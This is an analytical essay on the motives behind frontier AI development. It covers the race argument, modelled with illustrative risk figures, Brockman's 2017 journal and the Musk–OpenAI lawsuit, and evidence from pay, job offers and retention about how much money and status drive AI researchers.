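DeepMind had no serious rival when Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010. A motive that depends on racing rivals therefore cannot easily explain why they started, although it may explain how DeepMind behaved later. The founders also knew about the danger. In a 2011 interview with the blogger Alexander Kruel, Legg called AI his "number one risk for this century", and when the founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board to oversee the technology.

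By 2015 Google's DeepMind was the rival. On 25 May, Altman emailed Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the people who built it would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

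In this short email, Altman presented techno-determinism, the race argument, a mission and money as parts of one plan, so it is impossible to tell which he could have done without. He also did not explain what was wrong with Google.

Musk's objection to DeepMind was about power. Brockman testified that Musk asked the other guests at a 2015 dinner that led to OpenAI's founding whether they thought Hassabis was evil, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He feared an accident, but he also worried about who would control AGI. A rival's caution would not ease that worry, because even a well-run laboratory could give its owner too much power.

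In September 2017 OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit company, and Musk wanted control of it, at least at first. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They argued that since Musk feared Hassabis could create one, it made no sense to choose a structure that would allow Musk to do the same. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough. He left the board in February 2018 and, according to OpenAI, said that Google needed a relevant competitor.

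In the same letter, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They had worked with him for nearly two years and still could not tell. Outsiders who feel sure of his motives from his interviews have much less evidence.

Dario Amodei and other OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company gave as one reason for working at the frontier that many serious safety problems may appear only in systems with near-human abilities, so researchers need access to such systems to study them. This reason would apply even if there were only one laboratory and therefore no race.

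In its constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how it wants its models to think and behave, Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet". The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, having developers focused on safety at the frontier is better than leaving the field to others. It also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. By its own account, Anthropic is responding to a situation it would not have chosen. But it wrote the constitution for publication, and the document doesn't show why individual employees joined.

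One early decision supports Anthropic's account. Anthropic says it had a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the market leader. Holding Claude back was therefore expensive, so the decision is better evidence than a statement of values. What happened also shows why laboratories doubt that one laboratory's restraint changes much.

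Musk returned to the field in 2023 by founding xAI. That July, he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would build it. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which announced it would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. Within nine years, former founders and employees of OpenAI had started three more laboratories, each time promising to do the work better. People inside each new laboratory believed it made the future safer, but it also gave the existing laboratories another competitor.

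### Testing the argument with numbers

The first section's formula includes only risk, not AI's benefits. With the same invented risks, 10% from our system and 15% from a rival's, building looks better when *q*, the probability that a rival goes ahead anyway, is above two-thirds. If *q* is 0.9, abstaining leaves a risk of 0.9 × 15% = 13.5%, compared with 10% from building.

Keeping *q* at 0.9 but changing the formula's other assumptions gives different results:

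| Assumption | Risk if we abstain | Risk if we build |
|---|---|---|
| Our system replaces the rival's | 13.5% | 10% |
| If a rival also builds, each of us has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters | 13.5% | 12.25% |
| The same, but competition raises every builder's risk by a fifth | 13.5% | 14.7% |
| Both systems come into use, and each can independently cause a catastrophe | 13.5% | about 22% |
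| Our system replaces the rival's but is no safer | 13.5% | 15% |

#### If our entry speeds everyone up

A new competitor can make the others hurry, which leaves less time for safety work. In the third row of the table, this raises every builder's risk by a fifth, which makes building the worse choice. An increase of just over a tenth would be enough to make it so.

Andrej Karpathy, who advised the founders and had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company, Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. He warned that continuing to publish its research anyway might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale.

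Karpathy was wrong about OpenAI's prospects, but OpenAI's success also accelerated the competition. After ChatGPT appeared, Google declared a "code red" and merged its two main AI research groups under Hassabis. Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's partner Microsoft, said of Google in February 2023 that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Hassabis told The Guardian in 2025 that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer while researchers did more scientific work with it.

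These events don't show how much sooner AGI will arrive. Google had invented much of the underlying technology and might have released a chatbot a year or two later anyway. But the laboratory that OpenAI's founders feared most did speed up in response to OpenAI's product, an effect their argument left out.

#### If every laboratory thinks itself the safest

A laboratory might also be wrong about its own safety. If its system carries a 15% risk, like the rival's, building raises the total risk from 13.5% to 15%. If there is a chance *c* that the laboratory is right about its 10%, and its risk is otherwise 15%, its expected risk is 15% minus *c* times 5 percentage points. Building then lowers the total risk only if *c* is above 30%.

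If five laboratories each believe that they are the safest, at most one of them is right, and an outsider with no other information would give each a chance of 20% or less. A laboratory can object that it only needs to be clearly safer than whoever would take its place, and several of the five could be right about that. It would still need better evidence than its own good intentions, since its rivals have good intentions too.

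Brockman expressed such confidence in a January 2018 email to Musk, writing that he and his OpenAI colleagues believed they were "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. He was trying to keep a donor, so he may have sounded surer than he felt.

Estimates of rivals can be biased as well. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. This is sensible advice for a business that could lose its market. But when the risk of a rival succeeding is used as a reason to build AI, overestimating the rival makes building look more justified.

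Each laboratory also treats the others' plans as fixed. Five laboratories could each be willing to stop if the other four did, yet all continue because each concludes from the others' plans that somebody is almost certain to build AGI.

#### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the frontier laboratories reply that a careful competitor can make its rivals safer. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies have to copy a rival's good safety practice if customers, employees or governments approve of it. Suppose this lowers the rival's risk from 15% to 12%. If each laboratory again has an even chance of finishing first, the total risk from building is 10.9%. Even if competition raises every builder's risk by a fifth, the total is 13.1%, slightly below the 13.5% from abstaining.

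They can add that one more laboratory hardly speeds up a field where some of the world's richest companies already compete. This argument is stronger for a laboratory founded in 2023 than for OpenAI in 2015, when there were fewer competitors. It also defends a single company better than the whole group, because each can call its own contribution small even though together they create the race.

The reply is reasonable, but the difference between 13.1% and 13.5% is tiny compared with the uncertainty in every figure behind it. Nobody has measured how much safety practice spreads between laboratories or how much risk each new competitor adds. People can therefore choose plausible values that justify building AGI or not building it, whichever they already prefer for other reasons. Even someone who makes the argument sincerely may have started with the conclusion. Whether the argument still holds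 without rivals is a separate question.

### Greg Brockman's journal

In 2017 Brockman kept private notes on the negotiations over OpenAI's future. Musk's lawyers obtained them for the lawsuit and emphasised one line: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 4 May 2026 Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money in the company, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026).

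#### When he wrote the line about $1 billion

Reports differ on the date of the entry. Fortune (2026) puts it in September 2017, citing Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 order sending the case to trial. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, places it days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) gives only the year.

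September is the best-supported date because it comes from the court order. On 22 September Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, told him that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the non-profit, so an entry from the last week of that month would fit both accounts. However, Brockman and Altman gave Musk a similar assurance at a meeting on 6 November. If Atkins meant that assurance, her account conflicts with the order.

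The exact day matters because the founders spent the first part of September openly discussing how to divide the shares of a new for-profit company. Wondering how to reach $1 billion would be an ordinary, if ambitious, question about the terms during those talks, but it would look much worse a few days after a promise to stay non-profit. The rest of the entry seems to fit the talks better. Fortune reports that Brockman called the moment the only chance to "get out from Elon" and wrote that Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics".

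#### Mission and control

The longest published extracts concern 6 November 2017. OpenAI released them in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) to answer Musk's lawyers, who had quoted shorter passages. Both sides chose passages that suited them, as Musk's filing left out much of the surrounding text and OpenAI's post left out the line about $1 billion.

After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that the two had concluded they "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. They doubted that a non-profit could raise the billions they thought AGI would need. They also wanted to be free of Musk, and Brockman wrote that the "true answer is that we want him out".

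He also worried about honesty. He wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because if they became a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". After meeting Musk, he added that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt". In its commentary, OpenAI argues that these notes show why the two men refused to make the commitment, and that nobody lied. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports, however, that the judge cited the note about a lie when she refused to dismiss Musk's fraud claims.

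This passage also shows how a short extract can mislead. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reported that Brockman had called his public commitment to the non-profit mission "a lie". But he had written that a commitment would turn out to be a lie under certain conditions, and gave this as a reason not to make it.

For Brockman, raising money was a matter of status as well as a way to fund a laboratory. Musk had told him that nobody would give a non-profit the sums it needed. Brockman wrote that if they raised the money, they would have shown Musk "that we can outperform him even at something he's great at".

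#### What he said about money

Cross-examining Brockman, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked whether he just happened to be $30 billion richer. "Compensation was certainly secondary to the mission," Brockman answered, according to Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit* (2026). He added that he received the stake in 2018, when nobody knew whether OpenAI would succeed commercially. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026) reports that, in sworn testimony before the trial, he had agreed that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but said that "it definitely mattered".

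Musk's lawyers suggested that Brockman was understating how much money motivated him. Brockman testified that he had once planned to give $100,000 to OpenAI's non-profit but never did. In 2017 Altman also gave him a share of Altman's family investment office, then worth $10 million. Neither fact is strong evidence of why he worked on AI, since a person can be devoted to a project without donating to it.

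He also weighed money against a mission to benefit humanity in a diary entry from August 2017, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. The letter that he and Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman on 20 September is more revealing. In it, they admitted that they had let the idea of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They had not objected to Musk's demand for control because they thought their own shares were good enough.

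Other evidence suggests that Brockman could have accepted less money. In the same letter, he and Sutskever said they would give up their equity if working with Musk required it. In November, Brockman ranked a b-corp with suitable controls as the best way forward, a well-funded non-profit second, and leaving to do "our own thing" third. He probably would not have put a non-profit second if wealth had been essential to him. But the offer to give up equity was part of a negotiation, and OpenAI chose to publish the ranking.

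It is therefore fair to call money a secondary motive in these records, though not an unimportant one. Money alone did not bring Brockman to AI, but it affected his view of how to organise OpenAI, and for a time it made him overlook a danger he considered enormous. His journal does not show whether he would have stayed at OpenAI for nine more years on a salary.

#### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that the time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal.

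The jury therefore never decided whether Brockman and Altman had betrayed the mission, or why they acted as they did. Associated Press' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* notes that people still dispute how much profit mattered in OpenAI's change of structure, though the cost of the technology clearly limited the founders' choices. Even a founder with no interest in wealth could turn to investors, who expect a return, to raise the billions needed.

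### Curiosity and recognition

The founders seldom mention curiosity in the emails from the lawsuit. Most of these emails are about funding, hiring and control, so curiosity would seldom come up even if it were the founders' main motive. The best-known statement about curiosity comes from Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI.

*The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 article in The New Yorker, describes a conversation at a Royal Society conference between Geoffrey Hinton and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book about the dangers of superintelligence. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and he was pessimistic about it because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give "the usual arguments", but the truth was that "the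 prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Hinton was echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and said that scientists go ahead with something "technically sweet" and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Hinton's remark is good evidence because it made him look worse than the usual arguments would have. But it was a witty reply from one scientist, who thought the danger was at least half a century away. He did not say he would accept the same risk for himself or his children within ten years.

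Hinton later gave different explanations. When he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, he told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. By then he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. After winning the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, he said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but worried that systems more intelligent than people might eventually take control.

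Hinton cited curiosity while he was doing the research and inevitability when he looked back on it. We would expect that order if people justify their choices afterwards, and his word "excuse" suggests he was aware of doing this. But two remarks eight years apart are weak evidence of his motives, and he may always have believed both reasons.

*The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, also emphasizes curiosity. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length and presents him as a scientist who wants AI in order to understand nature. The interviews give the book detail that no outsider could supply, but they also mean that much of the evidence about Hassabis's motives comes from Hassabis himself. His decision to have DeepMind work on predicting the shapes of proteins, which won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, supports the portrait. However, he has led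 Google's effort to compete with ChatGPT since 2023, even though he would have preferred a slower approach to AI.

Karen Hao had less help from OpenAI in writing *Empire of AI* (2025), her critical history of the company. She drew on internal documents and about 300 interviews, many with current and former staff. She had also interviewed Brockman at OpenAI's offices in 2019, when he told her that he wanted to work on AGI for the rest of his life. In 2015 he had written in his notes that he would do anything to help bring it about, even work as a janitor.

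Hao did not think a janitor's job would have satisfied him. She thought he wanted a place in history, and she reports that while he was a chief technology officer, he challenged a group of young entrepreneurs to name a famous one, and they struggled. Her account of his motives is an interpretation, but it fits his private remark about outperforming Musk, which she could not have influenced.

Brockman also told her that he was drawn to problems that "will not play out in the same way if I don't participate". This is nearly the opposite of the excuse Hinton consoled himself with in 2023, that his own part had made no difference.

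## What pay, job moves and refused offers show about money and status

Brockman's journal records what he thought about money, while people's choices between job offers can show how much money they will give up for other things they want. Suppose a biologist turns down $100,000 a year at a firm that keeps its research secret and accepts $80,000 at one that lets her publish. If the jobs are otherwise alike, being able to publish is worth at least $20,000 a year to her. Economists call this pay gap a compensating differential. In principle, the same method could estimate how much people value interesting problems or working for a company with an attractive mission.

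### What scientists pay to publish

The best scientists get better offers of every kind, so comparing the salaries of scientists who can publish with those of scientists who can't is misleading. Suppose a strong scientist can earn $80,000 at a secretive firm or $60,000 at an open one, while a weaker scientist can earn $60,000 or $45,000. Each would earn 25% less at the open firm. But if the strong scientist chooses the open firm and the weaker one chooses the secretive firm, both earn $60,000, and publishing appears to cost nothing.

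Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing different offers to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing a job search in 1998 or 1999. After he removed jobs outside research and people with only one offer, 66 biologists remained, with 166 offers and an average salary of just over $60,000. Jobs that allowed publishing paid about the same as other jobs across the whole sample, but roughly 25% less when he compared offers to the same person.

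The gap remained when Stern adjusted for share options, bonuses, promotion prospects and type of employer. When he left out academic jobs, it was smaller and only marginally significant. He also asked the biologists to rank their offers. Of the 53 who did, 16 said the best-paid job also gave them the most freedom to choose projects. With two or three offers each, a little over 20 would have said so by chance, so the rankings add only modest support.

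The 25% figure also depends on very few job offers. More than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so at most about a dozen of the 123 offers with usable details did not. The estimate can come only from biologists who had offers of both kinds.

Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret. A firm that takes part in open science may hear of discoveries sooner, become more productive and pass on some of the gain in higher salaries. This would hide part of the discount, so the biologists may have valued publishing at more than 25% of their pay. But publishing can also help a scientist get a better job later, so some of the discount may be an investment in future pay.

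People also differ widely from the average. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from firms that differed only in how much they allowed staff to publish. Some wanted a large premium to give up publishing, but others seemed to regard publishing as a burden. In a later survey of more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering, reported in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), they found that some would refuse to give up publishing at virtually any price. But more than a third of those most likely to look for research jobs in industry would give it up for no extra pay.

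A secretive employer can hire people who do not mind secrecy and pay them little or no extra. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that doctoral students who preferred industry already cared less about academic science and more about salary and resources than those who preferred universities. A small pay gap between open and secretive firms may therefore mean only that enough people are indifferent to secrecy to fill the secretive jobs. The gap reveals little about the scientists most committed to open science, because they never applied.

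Candidates who cared about recognition from their peers asked for more money to give up publishing, and so did those who wanted to contribute to society. The amount they asked for therefore reflects both a desire for status and something close to a sense of mission. The salaries were also hypothetical.

### What changed when AI researchers left universities

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021 by matching scientific papers' authors to confidential Census Bureau records of employment and quarterly earnings. The study matched 63% of paper-author pairs.

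The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals as well as technology companies. "AI researchers" are people who had published most in AI, machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition, natural language processing, mathematical optimisation or data science.

Pay rose fastest at the top:

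| Annual earnings of AI researchers, in 2015 dollars | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, threshold of the top 1% | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities, threshold of the top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 |

The gap between the two groups grew from about $294,000 to $1.5 million. Most researchers in industry earned far less. Between 2011 and 2021, men in industry averaged $158,000 a year and women $113,000. Average pay for AI researchers at universities fell by 22% after inflation between 2001 and 2021, probably in part because the field had gained many low-paid doctoral students and part-time teachers.

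The figures include income from vested shares and exercised options. They leave out unexercised options and any later rise in share value, so they miss much of what an early employee of a successful start-up gains.

Akcigit and colleagues also examined what happened to people who left universities between 2004 and 2018. Those who leave may differ from those who stay put, so the team compared them with researchers of similar age, in the same field, who moved from one university to another. Three years after the move, the differences were large:

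| Outcome | Researchers who left for industry, relative to those who changed universities |
|---|---|
| Chance of publishing a paper in a given year | 30 percentage points lower |
| Papers per year | about 65% lower |
| Chance of obtaining a patent in a given year | 6 percentage points higher |
| Patents per year | about 530% higher |
| Earnings | 63% higher |

The increase in patents is small in absolute terms. Those who left had averaged 0.06 patents a year, so a rise of 530% would bring their average to about 0.4. The fall in papers matters more, because they had written about two a year and most had published in any given year.

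The 63% pay rise is weak evidence that these researchers traded academic freedom for money, because they started from a low base. Judging by the averages in the appendix, before the move they earned about 37% less than the researchers who went on to change universities, so a 63% rise would bring the two groups roughly level. Many were probably leaving doctoral or temporary posts, and may have cared more about earning a normal professional salary than about becoming rich.

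They had also written fewer papers before they left, 2.1 a year compared with 3.4 for those who changed universities. This fits Roach and Sauermann's finding that students who care less about academic science prefer industry. It could also be because they were earlier in their careers.

Computing power is another possible reason for leaving universities. After 2017, the share of university AI researchers under 40 who moved each year to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share who moved to other firms stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues connect the rise with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Transformers improve with more data and computing power, and the large firms had plenty of both. But these firms could also pay well, so either attraction could explain the moves.

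Some university AI researchers took outside work without giving up their academic posts. The share with a second job outside higher education rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The team that compiled these figures thinks the true shares are higher because its records leave out most consulting.

### The bidding since 2025

The Census records end before the pay boom that followed ChatGPT, and most of what is known about top researchers' pay since then comes from journalists' sources.

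Meta founded its Superintelligence Labs in 2025 and began hiring from rivals, including Ruoming Pang, who had led the development of Apple's AI models. His package was reportedly worth more than $200 million. According to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026), he left for OpenAI after seven months. If most of the package was in shares that vest over several years, as is usual, he gave up most of it. But OpenAI, which had reportedly courted him for months, did not disclose its offer, so outsiders can't tell whether he lost money by moving.

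Ethan Knight stayed at Meta's new laboratory for only a few weeks before joining OpenAI. Bert Maher left Meta for Anthropic after 12 years. Avi Verma, whom Meta had expected to hire from OpenAI, backed out. Luke Metz left OpenAI for the start-up Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in 2026 and then joined Meta in August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). None of these accounts includes the terms the person accepted or refused.

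The figures vary a good deal in how well they are established:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic bought back 179.9 million shares at $25.91 each in April 2026 | Anthropic's S-1 |
| Anthropic sold shares at $83 when it listed in November 2026, and they opened at $111.50 | public offering and market price |
| Meta's package for Pang was worth more than $200 million | press reports |
| OpenAI employees earn about $1.5 million a year in salary and shares | Wall Street Journal, cited by Observer |
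| Pang's pay at OpenAI | undisclosed |
| Metz joined Meta | one unnamed source |

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* gives the listing prices, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) confirms that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion.

A very large offer is better evidence of what the employer wants than of what the researcher wants. Someone who would gladly do the work for $300,000 a year can end up with $200 million if two rich companies compete for them. Accepting the money doesn't show that the person is greedy, since few people ask to be paid less. A refusal can be more informative, but only if we know what the person expected to give up.

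The examples are also unrepresentative. Journalists look for enormous pay packages and embarrassing departures, so these reports are unlikely to include a researcher who turned down a modest raise, or one who accepted Meta's offer and stayed.

### When refusing $50 million pays

A hypothetical researcher holds $20 million of unvested shares at one laboratory and declines a rival's $50 million offer. At today's prices she has given up $30 million, which looks like loyalty or principle.

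Only the unvested shares matter here, because she would keep her vested ones if she left. If she expects the unvested shares to triple before they vest, staying is worth $60 million to her and she has chosen the better-paid option. The result depends on her forecast:

| What she expects her $20 million of shares to do | Expected value of staying | Result of refusing $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Halve | $10 million | gives up $40 million |
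| Stay the same | $20 million | gives up $30 million |
| Double | $40 million | gives up $10 million |
| Rise to 2.5 times their value | $50 million | breaks even |
| Triple | $60 million | gains $10 million |

She doesn't have to be certain. If she thinks the shares will either triple or keep their present value, staying is worth more on average when she puts the chance of tripling above 75%. If she thinks they will either triple or halve, that chance has to be above 80%. She would also want to allow for the risk of losing her job before the shares vest. If the rival's $50 million is also in shares, she has to forecast their price too.

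Such hopes were plausible in 2026. Anthropic's listing price in November was 3.2 times what it had paid employees and other holders for their shares in April. Shares worth $20 million at the April price were worth $64 million at the listing price.

But the sellers in April could not have been sure of this. The company spent about $4.66 billion on shares from selected holders, including current and former employees, International Business Times reported. Anyone certain that the price would triple within months would have had little reason to sell, unless they needed the cash. Some may have sold to spread their risk or give money away. An outsider who judges a refusal by today's price can easily mistake a good investment for a decision made on principle, or the reverse.

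Even if refusing an offer really costs a researcher $30 million, the refusal doesn't prove she acted on principle. She might like her colleagues, distrust the new manager or think the rival's models are worse. She might also already have $100 million in vested shares, so another $30 million would change her life very little. The calculation can show that money alone doesn't explain her choice, but other evidence is needed to find out what does.

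### Why people stay

The same problem applies to people who never receive an outside offer. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than their holders would have to pay for the shares. Of this, $50.1 billion came from options that had already vested. The unvested $48.1 billion averages about $9 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees, though it is not shared equally. Employees also hold restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that typically vest over several years.

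Unvested options give people a strong financial reason to stay. Restrictions on selling shares also delay the day when an employee can spend the money, but they don't give the same reason to stay. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that eligible Anthropic staff could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and a further 35% after the company publishes its annual results for 2026. Some of these restrictions also cover former employees, so they apply whether or not someone stays.

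Benson said Anthropic had lost very few employees but gave no retention rate, and even a rate could mislead because the company has grown so quickly. If 100 of the 940 people who worked there at the end of 2024 had left by September 2026, that would be almost 11% of the original group but less than 2% of the headcount at that date. Most recent recruits also have much of their equity still to vest, so it is too early to know how many will stay once it has vested.

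If departures rise sharply just after large blocks of shares vest, money was probably keeping some of those people in their jobs. A rise after a change in research direction or a safety incident would make other reasons more likely. Testing this would require individual vesting dates, which companies do not normally publish.

Hindustan Times reports that Amodei said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. Since the listing, employees can see the price of their shares every day. If a long delay lowered that price, they would lose money at once, and their reaction would be better evidence of their motives than what they said when caution cost them nothing.

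### Evidence on status

Scientists have traditionally gained status by publishing a discovery first. As Stern describes it, they give their findings away and receive credit, a reputation and access to better posts in return. A laboratory that keeps its best ideas secret therefore withholds public credit that many scientists want. If they cared enough about that credit, the laboratory would have to offer something else to hire them.

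The AI researchers who left universities published far less, but this drop does not directly measure how much their employers restricted publication. Some may have been allowed to publish but preferred to build products. Either way, enough of them accepted the change for industry to keep growing, so at least some did not consider public credit essential.

Researchers who gave up publishing may still have valued it a great deal. Sauermann and Roach found that candidates who thought highly of their own ability, and those from leading institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. AI labs compete for such people, so part of a frontier researcher's very high pay could be compensation for lost credit. But these candidates also wanted higher pay than others from firms that let them publish, so we can't tell from high salaries alone how much they minded secrecy.

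Percentages from other fields don't help much in estimating how much pay AI researchers would give up for recognition. A biologist who gives up 25% of a $60,000 salary loses $15,000 a year. Giving up 25% of the $1.5 million that OpenAI employees reportedly earn would mean losing $375,000 but keeping $1.125 million. People this well paid might give up a larger share of their income for recognition, because they would hardly notice the loss. Or they might give up less, because the laboratories may employ mainly people who never cared much about publishing.

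Researchers can also earn credit without publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach suggest that scientists who publish mainly to win respect might accept patents as a substitute, but those who want open knowledge for its own sake would not. Credit for a successful AI model could also be a substitute. If colleagues at rival laboratories know who made the crucial improvement, that researcher can have a high reputation among the few hundred people whose opinion matters most to them without writing a paper. Lambert heard rumours of disputes over credit at American laboratories, which suggests that some people care about this kind of recognition.

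#### Computing power and leadership

Researchers who ask for more computing power may want status, or they may only be interested in the problem and need the computing power to test their ideas. It is scarce even at a rich laboratory, and a large share shows colleagues that managers rate one person's project above another's. One way to distinguish the two motives would be to see whether researchers who have enough for their own experiments still object when a colleague gets more.

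A desire for authority is similarly hard to interpret, because even a scientist who cares only about the research has good reason to want control over it. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left at the end of 2025 after more than a decade. Meta had put Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, in charge of its new laboratory, and LeCun publicly criticised Wang's lack of experience in AI research. Pride may have played a part, since LeCun had won the field's highest honours and Wang was not a scientist of comparable standing. But LeCun had also argued for years that the language models Meta was racing to build would not lead to human-level intelligence.

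Offers of titles such as chief scientist at least show that employers expect some candidates to value status, since otherwise they could offer only money. Observer reports that OpenAI did not disclose Pang's title, so even in this well-publicised case an outsider can't tell whether he gave up money for a more senior role.

#### Pay as a measure of rank

Money can be a form of status. Scott Alexander, for example, has remarked on tech workers who worry that they will be merely well off. Press reports of very large pay packages make it easy for researchers to compare their pay with a former colleague's.

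The desire for money and the desire for status can therefore predict the same choice. They predict different choices when one offer pays more but keeps the amount private, and another pays less but brings more recognition. A person who wants to buy things or give to charity should take the first, while a person who wants to be admired might take the second. Public reports of offers give too little detail to make this comparison.

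### Moving between laboratories and entering the field

Almost all the well-known offers since 2025 went to people who already worked on advanced AI. When Metz moved from OpenAI to Meta, the reason could have been money, colleagues or a particular project, but he would have been building frontier models at either company. His move therefore doesn't show whether he would have left the field if no laboratory had paid more than an ordinary technology company.

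High pay could draw new people into frontier work, or it could just move existing researchers between employers and make them richer. The first effect would matter much more to anyone who hopes to slow AI down by reducing the rewards. If high pay draws in people who would otherwise have become academics or financial traders, halving everyone's pay would shrink the workforce. Otherwise, most researchers would stay where they are.

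The Census data come closest to answering this because they include people who moved from universities into industry, but they do not distinguish frontier laboratories from other employers. Pay and access to computing power also rose over the same years. Separating their effects would require a case where pay changed but the research did not, such as a company that cut the value of share awards without reducing its supply of chips.

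Akcigit and colleagues counted about 3,800 AI researchers at universities around 2000, the earliest period in their data, and about 12,000 around 2020. The average pay of these academics fell over that time after adjusting for inflation, so academic salaries plainly did not attract them. Many may have found the subject fascinating, but some surely knew that a doctorate in AI could lead to a very well-paid job later. A student who accepts five years of low pay for that reason is as interested in money as one who joins a company straight away.

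Students who chose AI in 2025 had also seen the headlines about nine-figure pay packages. To learn whether pay attracted them, a researcher would need to know which job offers from outside AI they turned down and what those jobs paid. The comparison would also need to include people who refused to work at any frontier laboratory, but they do not appear in any laboratory's payroll or departure figures.

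## What open letters and resignations show about willingness to slow down

Job moves show what researchers choose while every laboratory keeps building. In letters and forum posts, some researchers have also said what they would want or do if the other laboratories slowed down. These statements are the closest thing to a test of how much their motives depend on the race. A few people have resigned while the race continued, which provides evidence on the same question.

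Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. In a textbook prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by pressing on even when the others stop. But a researcher who builds AI only because of the race would be glad to stop once the others had.

| Researcher | If rivals stop | If rivals continue | Wants a rule that binds everyone? |
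|---|---|---|---|
| Builds only because of the race | stops | continues | yes |
| Wants to win but fears the race | continues unless a rule prevents it | continues | yes |
| Likes the work, the pay or the mission and sees little danger | continues | continues | no |
| Thinks the work is wrong whatever rivals do | stops | stops | yes |

Three of these four people would support a binding slowdown, so support for one is little evidence of why they build AI. A promise to stop when others stop would be more informative, provided that the person making it would lose something by breaking it.

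### "Pacing the Frontier"

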